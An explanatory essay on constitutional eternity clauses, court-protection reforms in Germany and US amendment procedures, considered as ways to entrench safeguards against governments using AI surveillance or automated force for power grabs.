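A party with enough seats can meet any supermajority threshold, as Fidesz and then Tisza did in Hungary, but an eternity clause forbids an amendment however many members vote for it. Such clauses have become more common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, found them in 17 percent of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988 and 53 percent of those from 1989 to 2013. The count includes every unamendable clause, whatever it protects and whether or not it has ever prevented an amendment.

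### What Article 79(3) protects

Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of Germany into states, the states' basic role in federal lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those two articles cover human dignity, democracy, the separation of powers, the rule of law, and the federal and social character of the state. Most individual rights are in Articles 2 to 19, and Article 79(3) protects them only as far as they express one of these principles. In 1996 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a two-thirds majority could abolish the right to asylum.

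The drafters, reacting to Weimar, knew that a clause would not stop a revolution, but some hoped it would at least keep a revolution from appearing legal.

The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag can ask the court to review an amendment, and individuals can file a complaint if it affects their own rights. The court then compares the amendment with the protected principles, but it has not yet struck down an amendment.

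### Wiretaps, bugs and the European Union

The first major test concerned wiretaps. After the occupation of West Germany ended, the United States, Britain and France kept the right to monitor its post and telephones, as the European Court of Human Rights recounted in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). In 1968 the Bundestag amended Article 10, which protects private communications, so that West Germany could take over this work. When surveillance served to protect the state or the democratic order, a statute could now replace court review with review by bodies that parliament appoints, and let the security agencies keep the surveillance secret from its targets.

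The state of Hesse challenged the amendment, and in December 1970 the court upheld it by five votes to three. The majority thought Article 79(3) stopped parliament from abandoning the protected principles but not from modifying them for good reasons. It also relied on the idea of militant democracy. However, the majority read the amendment as requiring officials to inform people afterwards if this can no longer do any harm. It therefore struck down a statutory rule that excluded such notice, according to *Klass and Others v. Germany*.

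The dissenting judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), thought the amendment was void. They argued that it plainly allowed surveillance without any notice, and that judges should not save an amendment by interpreting it contrary to its wording. Von Schlabrendorff had experienced unchecked state power under the Nazis, and had helped smuggle a bomb onto Hitler's plane in 1943.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) concerned a 1998 amendment that let investigators bug a home if they suspected someone there of a particularly serious crime and other methods were hopeless or disproportionately difficult. They normally needed a time-limited warrant from three judges. The court upheld the amendment but ruled that everyone has a core of private life that the state may never enter, however serious the crime. That core includes a suspect's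 talk with his wife about his feelings, but not a conversation about a robbery he has committed. If officers overhear something from the core by accident, they must stop listening, delete the recording and not use it.

Much of the statute failed this test or others. It listed some crimes that were not serious enough, and its rules on informing people and destroying data were too weak. The court gave parliament until June 2005 to correct it, and investigators bugged homes far less often afterwards.

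Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, would have struck down the amendment as well. Investigators can't tell whether a conversation is intimate until they have listened to it, so the dissenters thought investigators would intrude on the core before they could protect it. The two judges also repeated the 1970 objection to saving an amendment by reading in limits that its wording doesn't contain. If the court always does this, parliament can write almost anything into the constitution and leave judges to supply the limits.

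The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009) concerned the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more powers. The court held that no German institution may give up the principles behind Article 79(3), and that nobody may weigh democracy against other interests. Parliament had to keep real influence over criminal law, the use of force, the budget, social policy and culture. Yet the court approved the treaty and only delayed ratification until parliament had given itself a larger say in later EU decisions. In *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, Schönberger (2009) complained that no other judgment of the court had an argument so at odds with its result.

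His complaint also fits the earlier rulings, though less well. In all three cases the judges claimed a strong power and then approved the main measure before them. They may have been wise to avoid confronting a two-thirds majority, and they did win better statutes. But nobody knows how the court would fare if it struck down a determined government's amendment.

### AI surveillance and automated force

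German constitutional law already restricts the automated analysis of private messages. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 14 July 1999* (1999) extended Article 10 of the Basic Law to the processing and later use of messages that the state had lawfully intercepted. An agency would need a separate justification to use AI to sort old recordings by the speakers' political views. But a two-thirds majority can narrow Article 10, as one did in 1968, and Article 79(3) protects only its core from amendment.

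That core may be small. Hans-Jürgen Papier, the court's president in 2004, later advised the Bundestag on laws that make companies store everyone's phone and internet connection records. He noted that the court had not treated such storage in itself as a breach of the dignity core. But the 2010 ruling he was discussing also held that Germany's constitutional identity forbids the state to record everything citizens do with their freedom. Amodei's example of a government that records and analyses every public conversation would probably violate that prohibition, even if two thirds of both chambers had amended the Basic Law to permit it, but a system that monitored only people the government called extremists might not violate it.

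Governments could also use AI to answer the dissenters of 2004. The majority had thought that police might have to forgo purely automatic recording, so that an officer could switch off the bug at once. A government could now propose software that recognizes intimate talk and deletes it before anyone hears it. But the software would have to analyse the talk to recognize it, so the dissenters' objection would still apply. In 2018 the court held that automatic number-plate checks interfere with a driver's rights even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate immediately. By the same reasoning, using software to analyse and immediately delete intimate talk would probably still count as surveillance.

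The court's closest precedent on automated force is from 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat them as mere objects and violate their dignity. Since dignity is one of the protected principles, no amendment could revive that part of the law. A law authorizing a weapon programmed to sacrifice bystanders to save more people should fail for the same reason. But this reasoning concerns killing, so it would not help a parliament surrounded by drones that hadn't fired.

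The Lisbon judgment also protected the Bundestag's right to approve each deployment of the army abroad, but only against transfer to the EU. The court did not decide whether a two-thirds majority in Germany could abolish this right. Deployments inside the country fall under other rules.

An amendment that gave the chancellor sole command of an automated army, free from control by parliament or the courts, would almost certainly violate Article 20. But someone planning a power grab would have little reason to propose it, because he could get the same control through an ordinary law, a procurement contract or a software setting. Article 79(3) applies to none of these, although other parts of the Basic Law do. The court might also rule too late. It took about two and a half years to decide on the wiretapping amendment and almost six on the bugging amendment, though it can issue urgent orders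 within days.

### Ways round the clause

Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things that nobody may amend. A majority could therefore try to delete the clause first, as Fidesz did with Hungary's four-fifths rule. Portugal's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable, but in 1989 parliament amended the list of unamendable principles. No court reviewed this. Roznai regards the manoeuvre as a fraud on the constitution and thinks every such clause implicitly protects itself. Most German constitutional lawyers interpret Article 79(3) the same way. A drafter can prevent the argument by adding the clause to its own list.

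Replacing Germany's Basic Law under Article 146 would look more legitimate. That article provides that the Basic Law lapses when a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect, but it doesn't specify who may propose one, how the people adopt it or how large a majority they need. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the principles in Article 79(3) would bind the people when they adopt a new constitution. A government that controlled the media and used AI to identify its critics could hold a referendum, win it and claim to have followed Article 146. Its opponents would have to argue that the vote was not free, probably before judges whom the new constitution was about to replace.

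In Roznai's theory, an eternity clause binds parliament but cannot bind the people when they make a new constitution. The people delegate to parliament a limited power to change the constitution, much as an owner lets a trustee manage an estate but keeps the right to give it away.

Under this theory, if parliament adds an AI safeguard by amendment and declares it unamendable, a later parliament can still remove it, because it has the same authority. Only a new constitution could make the safeguard binding on later parliaments. In 2011, Bangladesh's governing party used an amendment to make large parts of the constitution unamendable. The High Court struck that clause down in December 2024, four months after protesters drove the prime minister out of the country.

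German drafters would therefore have to connect an AI rule to a principle that Article 79(3) already protects. They could state in the text that a ban on one-person command of automated forces implements the separation of powers. A court could then treat repeal of the ban as an attack on that principle, although the asylum ruling suggests it might not.

The difficulty of adding new eternity clauses has some advantages. In 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns that even a parliamentary consensus with strong public support may be unable to change such a provision. Very few rules about AI are certain enough to be made permanent, apart from the bare principle that no one branch may use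 automated force against the population.

### Limits that judges created

In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), India's Supreme Court created the equivalent of an eternity clause, which the constitution itself lacks. The court held, by seven votes to six, that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. The judges gave examples of this structure, such as democracy and the separation of powers, but did not agree on a complete list. The government responded within days by passing over three senior judges from the majority and appointing a dissenter as chief justice.

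Two years later, a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and voided her election to parliament. She declared an emergency, and parliament passed an amendment that put disputes over a prime minister's election beyond the reach of the courts. In November 1975 the Supreme Court used the basic structure doctrine to strike down the central part of that amendment, but it upheld her election because of retroactive changes parliament had made to the election law. In 1976 it ruled four to one that people the government had detained could not ask a court to release them during the emergency. Gandhi left office in 1977 because she lost an election she had called.

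Other courts have used similar doctrines to stop politicians from extending their time in office. In 2006 Benin's Constitutional Court annulled an amendment that members of parliament had passed to lengthen their own terms from four years to five. In 2010 Colombia's court blocked a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. Uribe was popular and might well have won, but he accepted the ruling and left office. *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria, 2018) defends such rulings in India, Colombia and Benin against the charge that they are undemocratic.

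Israel's Supreme Court went further in January 2024, when it struck down an amendment to a Basic Law. Israel has no complete constitution, only a set of Basic Laws, most of which parliament can amend by a simple majority. The governing coalition had passed the amendment in July 2023 by 64 votes to 0, with the opposition boycotting the vote. The amendment stopped courts from annulling decisions by the government or its ministers as unreasonable. The court split eight to seven on striking it down, but twelve of the fifteen judges held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases. Two of the eight had already retired and had less than two weeks left to sign judgments, and the government would have won without their votes.

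The court had better reasons to intervene than a German court would have had, because a bare majority had changed the rules alone. But it was also defending its own powers, as were the Indian judges who rejected a new system for appointing judges in 2015. In January 2019, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment on security checks for judges. Garlicki and Roznai explained in their *Introduction* (2019) to a collection on Europe's unamendable rules that no European court had previously done so by relying only on an unwritten core. Slovakia's parliament amended the constitution in December 2020 to take away the court's power to strike down amendments.

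### Courts that helped presidents

The 1982 constitution of Honduras limited presidents to one term and made the limit unamendable. Officials who proposed changing it were to lose their posts at once. In June 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a poll on whether to convene an assembly to write a new constitution. The army seized him and flew him to Costa Rica. His opponents cited the term limit to justify the coup, although Zelaya denied that he wanted another term.

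In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president in 2014. In April 2015 the new judges set aside the presidential term limit, holding that it violated freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics. Hernández ran again in 2017 and won an election with so many irregularities that the Organization of American States called for a new one.

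Bolivia's presidential term limit was an ordinary constitutional rule that voters could change in a referendum. President Evo Morales asked them to change it in February 2016, and 51 percent refused. In November 2017 the Constitutional Tribunal let him run anyway, ruling that term limits violated his political rights under the American Convention on Human Rights. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets that convention, rejected this view in 2021. By then Morales had run in the 2019 election and resigned after a disputed count, mass protests and a call from the army chief to step down.

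The judges in Honduras and Bolivia argued, as the Indian court had in 1973, that a higher principle overrode the constitution's text. In Ukraine, judges helped a president by using their power to review amendments. In 2010, shortly after several judges had resigned and been replaced, the Constitutional Court annulled a six-year-old amendment on procedural grounds. This gave President Viktor Yanukovych the wider powers that the amendment had taken from his office.

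### Who has the final word

An eternity clause gives judges the final word on questions that require interpretation rather than checking a number. In *Yaniv Roznai, Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, a review of Roznai's book, Hein (2017) asked why a court should protect the core of a constitution better than a blocking minority in parliament. He cited Bulgaria, where the Constitutional Court obstructed a judicial reform in 2003 by interpreting unamendable provisions too broadly, apparently to protect part of the judicial elite.

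An eternity clause enforced by judges may add protection to a supermajority rule because the two fail in different ways. A blocking minority can lose its seats in one election, whereas judges with long, staggered terms take years to replace. Someone planning a power grab would have to overcome both. But this advantage disappears if the same two-thirds majority can also appoint the judges or enlarge the court, so an eternity clause is only as strong as the rules that protect the court's structure. Turkey's Constitutional Court used to annul amendments, but has become far more restrained as the governing party has gained control of the judiciary, according to research that Garlicki and Roznai summarize. They also doubt that judicial review of amendments works against gradual erosion, in which no single amendment is bad enough to strike down.

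Roznai's practical defence of these clauses is more modest. Even if a majority can eventually remove one, it has to take an extra step and argue for it in public, and some members may hesitate. The clause also gives soldiers, officials and foreign governments a reason to treat what follows as illegal. This fairly describes what happened in Colombia, where the ruling ended the matter because the president and everyone around him accepted it.

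Honduras is a harder case for this defence, because a captured court's approval makes a breach look lawful. The 2015 ruling left Hernández in a stronger position than if there had been no court to rule on the question.

Drafters can reduce the risk by leaving less to interpretation. Ukraine's constitution bars parliament from passing an amendment before the Constitutional Court has given its opinion, which avoids the German problem of a ruling that comes years later. It also forbids any amendment during martial law or a state of emergency. That ban reduces flexibility, and it kept Ukraine from amending its constitution for years after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. But it applies when a leader is most likely to demand sole command of automated forces, and anyone can see whether he has broken it.

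## Acting before the threat holds enough seats: German court reforms, 2024 to 2026

Most constitutional safeguards depend on judges, but until December 2024 many of the rules protecting Germany's Federal Constitutional Court were in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority in the Bundestag could change. The Basic Law required the Bundestag and the Bundesrat to each elect half of the judges, and barred judges from sitting in parliament or government. Only the statute set the number of judges, their terms, their retirement age and the majority needed to elect them.

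### The warning from Poland

Poland's Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house in October 2015, enough to pass ordinary laws but far short of the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. The party took over the Constitutional Tribunal anyway. It voided the previous parliament's election of five judges and elected five of its own, although the Tribunal held that three of the earlier choices were lawful. That December, a new statute required the Tribunal to hear most cases in the order they arrived. To strike down a law, 13 of the 15 judges now had to sit and two thirds had to agree. When the Tribunal ruled against the statute in March 2016, the government refused to publish the ruling.

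*Resilience lite* (Böckenförde 2024) traced the German reform to this example and to the AfD's rise in the polls. The governing SPD, Greens and FDP agreed with the opposition CDU/CSU that a simple majority should not be able to do the same to Germany's own court.

### The amendment of December 2024

The Bundestag passed the amendment on 19 December 2024 by 600 votes to 69, with 489 needed, and the Bundesrat approved it the next day. Hamenstädt points out in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that Chancellor Olaf Scholz had lost a confidence vote in the Bundestag on 16 December, so an early election was coming. The four parties lost their two-thirds majority in that election two months later.

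| Rule | Before | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Two panels of eight judges each | Statute | Basic Law |
| One 12-year term, retirement at 68, no re-election | Statute | Basic Law |
| Judges stay until a successor takes over | Statute | Basic Law |
| Rulings bind the other branches | Statute | Basic Law |
| Two-thirds majority to elect a judge | Statute | Statute |
| Other chamber may step in if an election is blocked | No such rule | Basic Law allows it, statute sets the deadlines |
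| Most court procedure | Statute | Statute |

The substitute procedure begins if a chamber has not replaced a judge within two months of the end of the judge's term. The court is then asked to suggest candidates, though the chamber need not choose one of them. If the chamber still has not elected anyone three months later, the other chamber may fill the seat. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *It must not be possible for the rule of law* (2024) explains that a judge elected this way counts as the choice of the chamber that failed to act.

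The other chamber also requires a two-thirds majority, so the procedure helps only if the same party can't block both chambers. In the Bundesrat, 24 of the 69 votes are enough to block. Saxony-Anhalt, the only state with an AfD premier, has four votes.

### "Resilience lite" and the reply

Böckenförde called the plan half-hearted. A simple majority in the Bundestag could still lower the two-thirds requirement for electing judges and then elect its own candidates. The states' justice ministers had proposed putting that requirement into the Basic Law and requiring the Bundesrat's consent for changes to the court's statute. The four parties dropped both ideas. Böckenförde suspected that federal politicians had not wanted to give the states more power.

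Michael Eichberger, a former judge of the court, replied by explaining why the parties had hesitated. If the Basic Law required a two-thirds majority, a party with more than a third of the seats could block every appointment, and the majority couldn't change the rule because that would also take two thirds. But Eichberger found this worry convincing only if there was no way around a deadlock, and the reform created a substitute procedure for that case. It would have been better to entrench both the two-thirds rule and the substitute procedure.

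The omission matters less if a hostile majority wants to fill the court with supporters, because the amendment slows that down considerably. The Bundestag fills eight seats, each for 12 years, so in a four-year term it fills fewer than three on average. Paralysing the court would be easier. Most of the court's procedure is still in the statute, so a majority could try to copy the Polish rules on the order of cases and the votes needed to strike down a law. The court could annul such rules, but like the Polish Tribunal, it would then be ruling on its own powers against a government that might ignore it.

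### How a two-thirds rule becomes a weapon

A two-thirds rule for electing judges forces parties to agree on moderate candidates, as long as they all want a working court. A party that would benefit from a weaker court loses nothing by refusing every candidate. It can also demand concessions for its votes, such as a judge of its own.

This has already happened in Thuringia, where the AfD won 32 of 88 seats in September 2024. It used its blocking minority to hold up elections to the committee that helps appoint the state's judges.

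A supermajority rule can give a veto to a government's reluctant allies as well as to its opponents, so a blockade doesn't have to come from the extremes. In July 2025 the federal coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD called off a vote on three new constitutional judges because too many CDU/CSU members refused to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor whom the SPD had nominated. The delay was short. She withdrew in August, and in September the Bundestag elected a replacement and the two other candidates, including Günter Spinner, whom the court itself had suggested.

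### Saxony-Anhalt changes its constitution in time

Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state of about two million people, was due to elect a new Landtag (state parliament) on 6 September 2026. The AfD polled at 38 to 40 percent in the spring. In March, the CDU, the Left, the SPD, the FDP and the Greens introduced a joint bill. Together they had won 74 of the 97 seats in 2021, and they needed 65 to amend the constitution. The Landtag passed the bill in April, and the law is dated 4 May.

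After the reform, Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's *Verfassung des Landes Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) still requires two thirds of the members present, and at least a majority of all members, to elect each of the state constitutional court's seven judges. If the Landtag has not filled a seat after six months, the court now proposes a candidate, whom a majority of all members can elect. A candidate proposed by anyone else still needs two thirds. The constitution also fixes a seven-year term, allows one re-election and keeps judges in office until their successors arrive.

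The reform also requires the Landtag's consent when the state leaves a treaty with other states, not only when it joins one. The AfD wants to leave the treaties behind public broadcasting, and without this rule a premier might have tried to do so without parliament. If the Landtag fails to set an election date in time, the constitution now sets one. The reform rewrote the rules on members' immunity from prosecution. According to Mehr Demokratie (2026), a group that campaigns for direct democracy, the package was also meant to protect the state's civic education agency and the election of the Landtag's president.

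That last concern also came from Thuringia, where the AfD member chairing the first meeting of the new Landtag in 2024 refused to let the other parties vote on changing the rules for choosing a president. The dispute ended quickly because the state had a working constitutional court, which ruled against him the next day.

The provisions on the court took effect only when the new Landtag first met, after the AfD had won 43.8 percent of the vote and 39 of the 83 seats. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reports that the CDU won 15 seats, the SPD, Greens and Left eight each, and the BSW, a populist party that split from the Left, five.

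| Decision | Votes needed | AfD alone (39) | CDU, SPD, Greens and Left (39) | Those four with the BSW (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 56 | No | No | No |
| Elect a judge in the normal way, with everyone present | 56 | No | No | No |
| Elect the court's candidate after six months | 42 | No | No | Yes |
| Block a two-thirds decision, with everyone present | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

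Before the election, five parties had enough seats to amend the constitution against the AfD's wishes, but afterwards all parties except the AfD combined were 12 seats short. If the five parties had waited until the autumn, the AfD could have blocked both the reform and every new judge.

The four older parties cannot be sure of using the substitute procedure, because they are three votes short of the 42 it requires. The AfD is also three votes short, but it has shown that it can win votes from other parties. On 8 December the Landtag elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as premier by 44 votes in a secret ballot, so at least five members of other parties supported him. Even with 44 votes, the AfD could elect only a candidate whom the court had proposed. If neither side reaches 42, the sitting judges stay on.

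The reform did not bar the AfD from holding parliamentary office or passing ordinary laws. The party had already gained the Landtag's presidency on 6 October, as Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *AfD stellt Landtagspräsident* (2026) reported. It can also pass a law whenever enough opponents are absent, because laws need only a majority of the votes cast. Richter (2026), in *Alle da?*, concluded that nearly all members of the other parties must attend to stop it.

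### What haste cost

Brussels Signal's *German conservatives team up with hard left to change Saxony-Anhalt constitution* (2026) presented the reform as the other parties ganging up on the future strongest party. The complaint has some merit, because the five parties knew from the polls that they were restraining the AfD. But the new rules bind every party and leave the AfD free to govern, and the five parties had won their seats in an ordinary election. The reform is also much milder than banning the AfD, which Germans are debating separately.

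Mehr Demokratie supported the bill's aim, which makes the criticism in its *Stellungnahme Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Parlamentsreform 2026* (2026) harder to dismiss. The group objected that barely eight weeks separated the first and last readings and that no public hearing was planned. Six months earlier, the Landtag had rejected a lower threshold for small parties to win seats, saying there was too little time before the election. The bill's official reasons also cited fragmentation and polarization but did not mention that the AfD's expected gains had prompted it.

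Its main objection was to re-election, because a judge who wants a second term has a reason to please the politicians who decide on it. Judges on the Federal Constitutional Court can't serve a second term, a rule the same parties had praised in 2024. In Saxony-Anhalt they moved the weaker rule, which allows re-election, from statute into the constitution. That looks worse now than it did in March, because a judge seeking a second term needs two thirds of the Landtag, and so probably some AfD votes, unless the seat goes unfilled for six months and the court proposes the judge itself. Amending the constitution to bar re-election would also take AfD votes.

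### Mecklenburg-Vorpommern waits

In the neighbouring state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which also held an election in September 2026, the governing SPD and Left proposed a similar amendment with the Greens. The Landtag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verfassung des Landes Mecklenburg-Vorpommern* (2026) describes the two-thirds rule as a dilemma, because it prevents one side from filling the court alone but may also let a large enough hostile minority block all appointments.

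Under the bill, if the Landtag was deadlocked over a new judge, the court's seven judges and seven deputies would nominate three candidates after six months, and the Landtag would choose one by a majority of all its members. The bill's sponsors thought that if the required majority simply fell after a delay, a governing majority could cause a deadlock on purpose, wait, and elect its favourite. It would gain little from doing so if it had to choose one of the court's candidates. The sponsors also saw a flaw in letting the court choose its own new members, who would lack democratic backing.

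On 1 July the Landtag voted 45 to 26 for the bill, eight short of the 53 votes needed. The CDU and the AfD voted against it. The CDU had won 12 seats at the previous election, so its support would have been enough. According to *SPD, Linke und Grüne scheitern mit ihrem Versuch, das Recht zu schützen* (2026) by the Humanistische Union, a civil rights group that supported the bill, the CDU said the state's political situation gave no cause to act. The group suspected that the CDU was really afraid of being seen with the Left. If so, this was the state party's own choice, because the CDU in Saxony-Anhalt had co-sponsored that state's bill with the Left.

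The CDU's reason works badly for this kind of rule, because the need for the rule becomes obvious only when a hostile party holds a third of the seats, and by then that party can block the amendment. The reason is respectable for most laws, since legislators shouldn't rewrite a constitution for every danger that might arise.

The sponsors also added an unrelated clause on how long the state could use its permission to borrow, which gave anyone who disliked that clause a reason to reject the protection for the court.

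### Applying this to AI safeguards

Polls showed German parties roughly when they would lose their two-thirds majority, but no poll can show when a government will have automated enough of its army to ignore the people who could once refuse its orders. Drafters who want to limit one person's command of automated force should therefore act while they have a broad coalition, and expect to hear the CDU's argument that nothing has happened yet. An early safeguard would look less like a measure against a particular party than the German reforms did, because nobody knows which leader might attempt an AI-enabled power grab.

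Lawmakers should entrench the rules on the constitutional court first. A clause requiring the court to confirm each domestic operation gives little protection if a simple majority can add ten judges or retire half of the existing ones. Rules on the number of judges, their terms and their replacement are also less likely to prove wrong than rules about AI, because they do not depend on technology. Even so, Saxony-Anhalt's re-election rule shows that a court clause needs as much scrutiny as any other.

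Any body that must approve the use of AI systems needs a plan for empty seats. In January 2025 the White House removed three members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance. This left one member, too few for a quorum. A rule that keeps members in office until their successors arrive helps when terms run out, but not when a president dismisses them. The law must therefore also protect members against dismissal.

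The default should depend on which decision is blocked. Under the sample clause, automated systems already stay off when an approval is missing. If parliament can't agree on a new member of an approving body, the old member should stay, and after a fixed period an independent institution should nominate candidates whom parliament can elect by a simple majority of all its members. Every stage needs a deadline. Under the Mecklenburg-Vorpommern bill, the Landtag would choose among the court's nominees "subsequently", and an expert opinion for the Landtag warned that such a vague word could allow a long delay.

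## Passing a constitutional amendment in the United States

In Germany, two chambers can amend the Basic Law within weeks if they have the votes. Amending the US Constitution also requires the agreement of 38 states, and no amendment that Congress proposed after 1971 has been adopted. State constitutions are much easier to amend, but they bind only state and local government.

### The federal procedure

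Article V offers two ways to propose an amendment. The only one ever used requires approval by two thirds of the members voting in each house of Congress. The president cannot veto the proposal. Overriding a veto of a statute also takes two thirds of each house, so proposing an amendment that restrains a president takes no more votes in Congress than passing a statute over his veto.

Alternatively, a convention can propose amendments. Congress must call one if two thirds of the state legislatures, now 34, apply for it. A campaign for a balanced-budget amendment had 32 applications by 1983 and then stalled. A convention could bypass a Congress loyal to the president. But nobody knows whether the states could limit it to one subject or how its delegates would vote, and a convention called to restrain the president might propose weakening other checks instead.

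Three quarters of the states must then ratify. Congress decides whether state legislatures or special state conventions do this, and it has chosen conventions only once, to repeal Prohibition in 1933. It usually sets a deadline of seven years. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, and both must agree. Opponents can therefore stop an amendment by controlling one chamber in each of 13 states, and those states may have a very small share of the country's population.

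Members of Congress have introduced about 12,000 amendments since 1789, many of them duplicates. Congress sent 33 to the states, which ratified 27. The fastest ratification took 100 days in 1971, for the 26th Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18. The slowest was for the 27th, which delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Congress proposed it in 1789, and the states finished ratifying it in 1992, after Gregory Watson, a Texas student, revived it with a letter-writing campaign.

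The amendments that succeeded in the 1960s and 1970s were narrow, and neither party expected to lose much by them. Two of them fixed practical problems that recent events had exposed. President Kennedy's assassination left the country without a vice president for 14 months, and the 25th Amendment provided a way to fill such vacancies. In December 1970 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could lower the voting age for federal elections but not for state ones, so states faced the expense of keeping two lists of voters. Congress proposed the 26th Amendment three months later, by 94 votes to 0 in the Senate and 401 to 19 in the House.

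The closest precedent for a safeguard against a self-coup is the 22nd Amendment of 1951, which limits presidents to two elected terms. It exempted Harry Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it. An amendment on automated force could likewise first apply to the next president, which would make it easier to pass but would not bind the current one.

If any member of Congress has introduced an amendment limiting the government's own use of AI, it has attracted little attention and does not appear to have reached a vote. Amodei suggested such an amendment but did not provide a text.

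### How states amend their constitutions

Dinan (2026) reports in *State constitutional amendment processes and development of state declarations of rights* that every state except Delaware requires voters to approve constitutional amendments that the legislature proposes. Citizens can also propose amendments in 17 states, but legislatures have drafted the vast majority of recent ones.

States differ in how a legislature must approve an amendment before it goes to voters. Minnesota requires a simple majority of each house, California requires two thirds, and Virginia requires two votes with an election in between. Citizens who propose an amendment must instead collect signatures. California requires signatures equal to 8 percent of the last vote for governor, recently about 875,000, while North Dakota requires 4 percent of the population, or about 31,000. Nevada voters must approve a citizen-initiated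 amendment at two successive general elections.

Most states then require a simple majority of those voting on the question. Ballotpedia's *Five states certify measures on vote thresholds for ballot initiatives and amendments* (2025) counted 11 states that require more for amendments proposed by the legislature. Minnesota requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so leaving the question blank counts as a no. Since 2016, Colorado has required 55 percent to add to its constitution but only a simple majority to delete from it. This rule is poorly suited to protecting a safeguard, because plotters would need a smaller share of the vote to remove it than its supporters needed to adopt it.

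In recent decades voters have approved roughly three quarters of the amendments proposed by legislatures and fewer than half of those initiated by citizens. Some states approve a much smaller share. A campaigner's testimony to lawmakers, quoted in Michigan Public's *Some states will ask voters to make it harder* (2026), said that only 15 of 37 proposed amendments had passed in South Dakota since 2002. The four state amendments on electronic data and personal information that passed between 2014 and 2022 each won about 75 percent or more of the vote, enough to meet any of these thresholds.

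### Minnesota's amendment on AI and free speech

On March 4, 2026, a bipartisan group of Minnesota senators proposed amending the state constitution, which lets "all persons" speak, write and publish freely. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026) would have added a sentence saying that this right "does not apply to artificial intelligence". Voters would have decided on the amendment at the general election in November.

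Senator Erin Maye Quade, a sponsor, argued that free speech protects human beings and that AI programs are "platforms built by people". She cited a lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida teenager, in which Character.AI claimed constitutional protection for what its chatbot told him. Bomboy (2026), in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*, notes that a federal court ruled against the company on this point before the parties settled.

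John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, agreed that AI isn't an independent speaker, but objected that people use it as a tool to write and research, as they use a printing press or a camera, and that they keep their rights when they do. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that state constitutions traditionally extend liberty beyond the federal minimum, while this amendment would reduce liberty.

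The disagreement is about what the sentence covers. It would change very little if a court took it to mean only that a machine has no rights of its own, but it would affect nearly everyone who writes if it removed protection from text written with AI. The bill doesn't define artificial intelligence or specify which reading its sponsors intended. Even under the broader reading, companies and users could still rely on the First Amendment.

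SF 4114 was before the Senate's judiciary committee in mid-April and does not appear to have gone further. Reviving it would take a new bill once the newly elected legislature meets in January 2027.

The amendment would not have limited what the government does with AI. Minnesota's police could still have used AI to track protesters, and a governor could still have put one person in charge of a fleet of armed drones. The amendment would have removed a limit on the state, because officials who wanted to shut down an AI tool that exposed their misconduct would have faced one fewer constitutional objection. Maggy Krell's proposal in California does restrict the government's own use of AI, but only for writing laws.

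### The 2026 votes on thresholds

Voters in several states decided in 2026 how hard it should be to pass measures like these. Republican legislators had proposed most of the restrictions after citizens used initiatives to protect abortion and expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

| State | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, Amendment 4 (August 4) | Citizen-initiated amendments must win in all eight congressional districts | Rejected, 19.7% in favour |
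| North Dakota, Measure 1 | 60% for all amendments | Rejected, about 44% in favour |
| South Dakota, Amendment L | 60% for all amendments | Rejected |
| Utah | 60% for initiatives that raise taxes | Rejected |
| California, Proposition 43 | Two thirds for local taxes that pay for specific services | Rejected |
| Missouri, Amendment 6 | Initiatives become a fundamental right and lawmakers need 80% to propose changing them | Passed by 20 points |
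| Montana, CI-133 | Initiatives and referendums become a fundamental right | Passed by 30 points |

Missouri voted in August, and all the other votes took place on November 3. The August figure comes from *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives* (Winger, 2026), and the California result comes from *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes* (Yu, 2026). The measures in South Dakota and Utah lost by double digits, according to *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026).

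Missouri's Amendment 4 would have created the smallest blocking minority. If turnout were equal in the eight districts, half the voters in one district, about 6 percent of the state's total, could have defeated an amendment that everyone else supported. The rule would not have applied to the legislature's own proposals.

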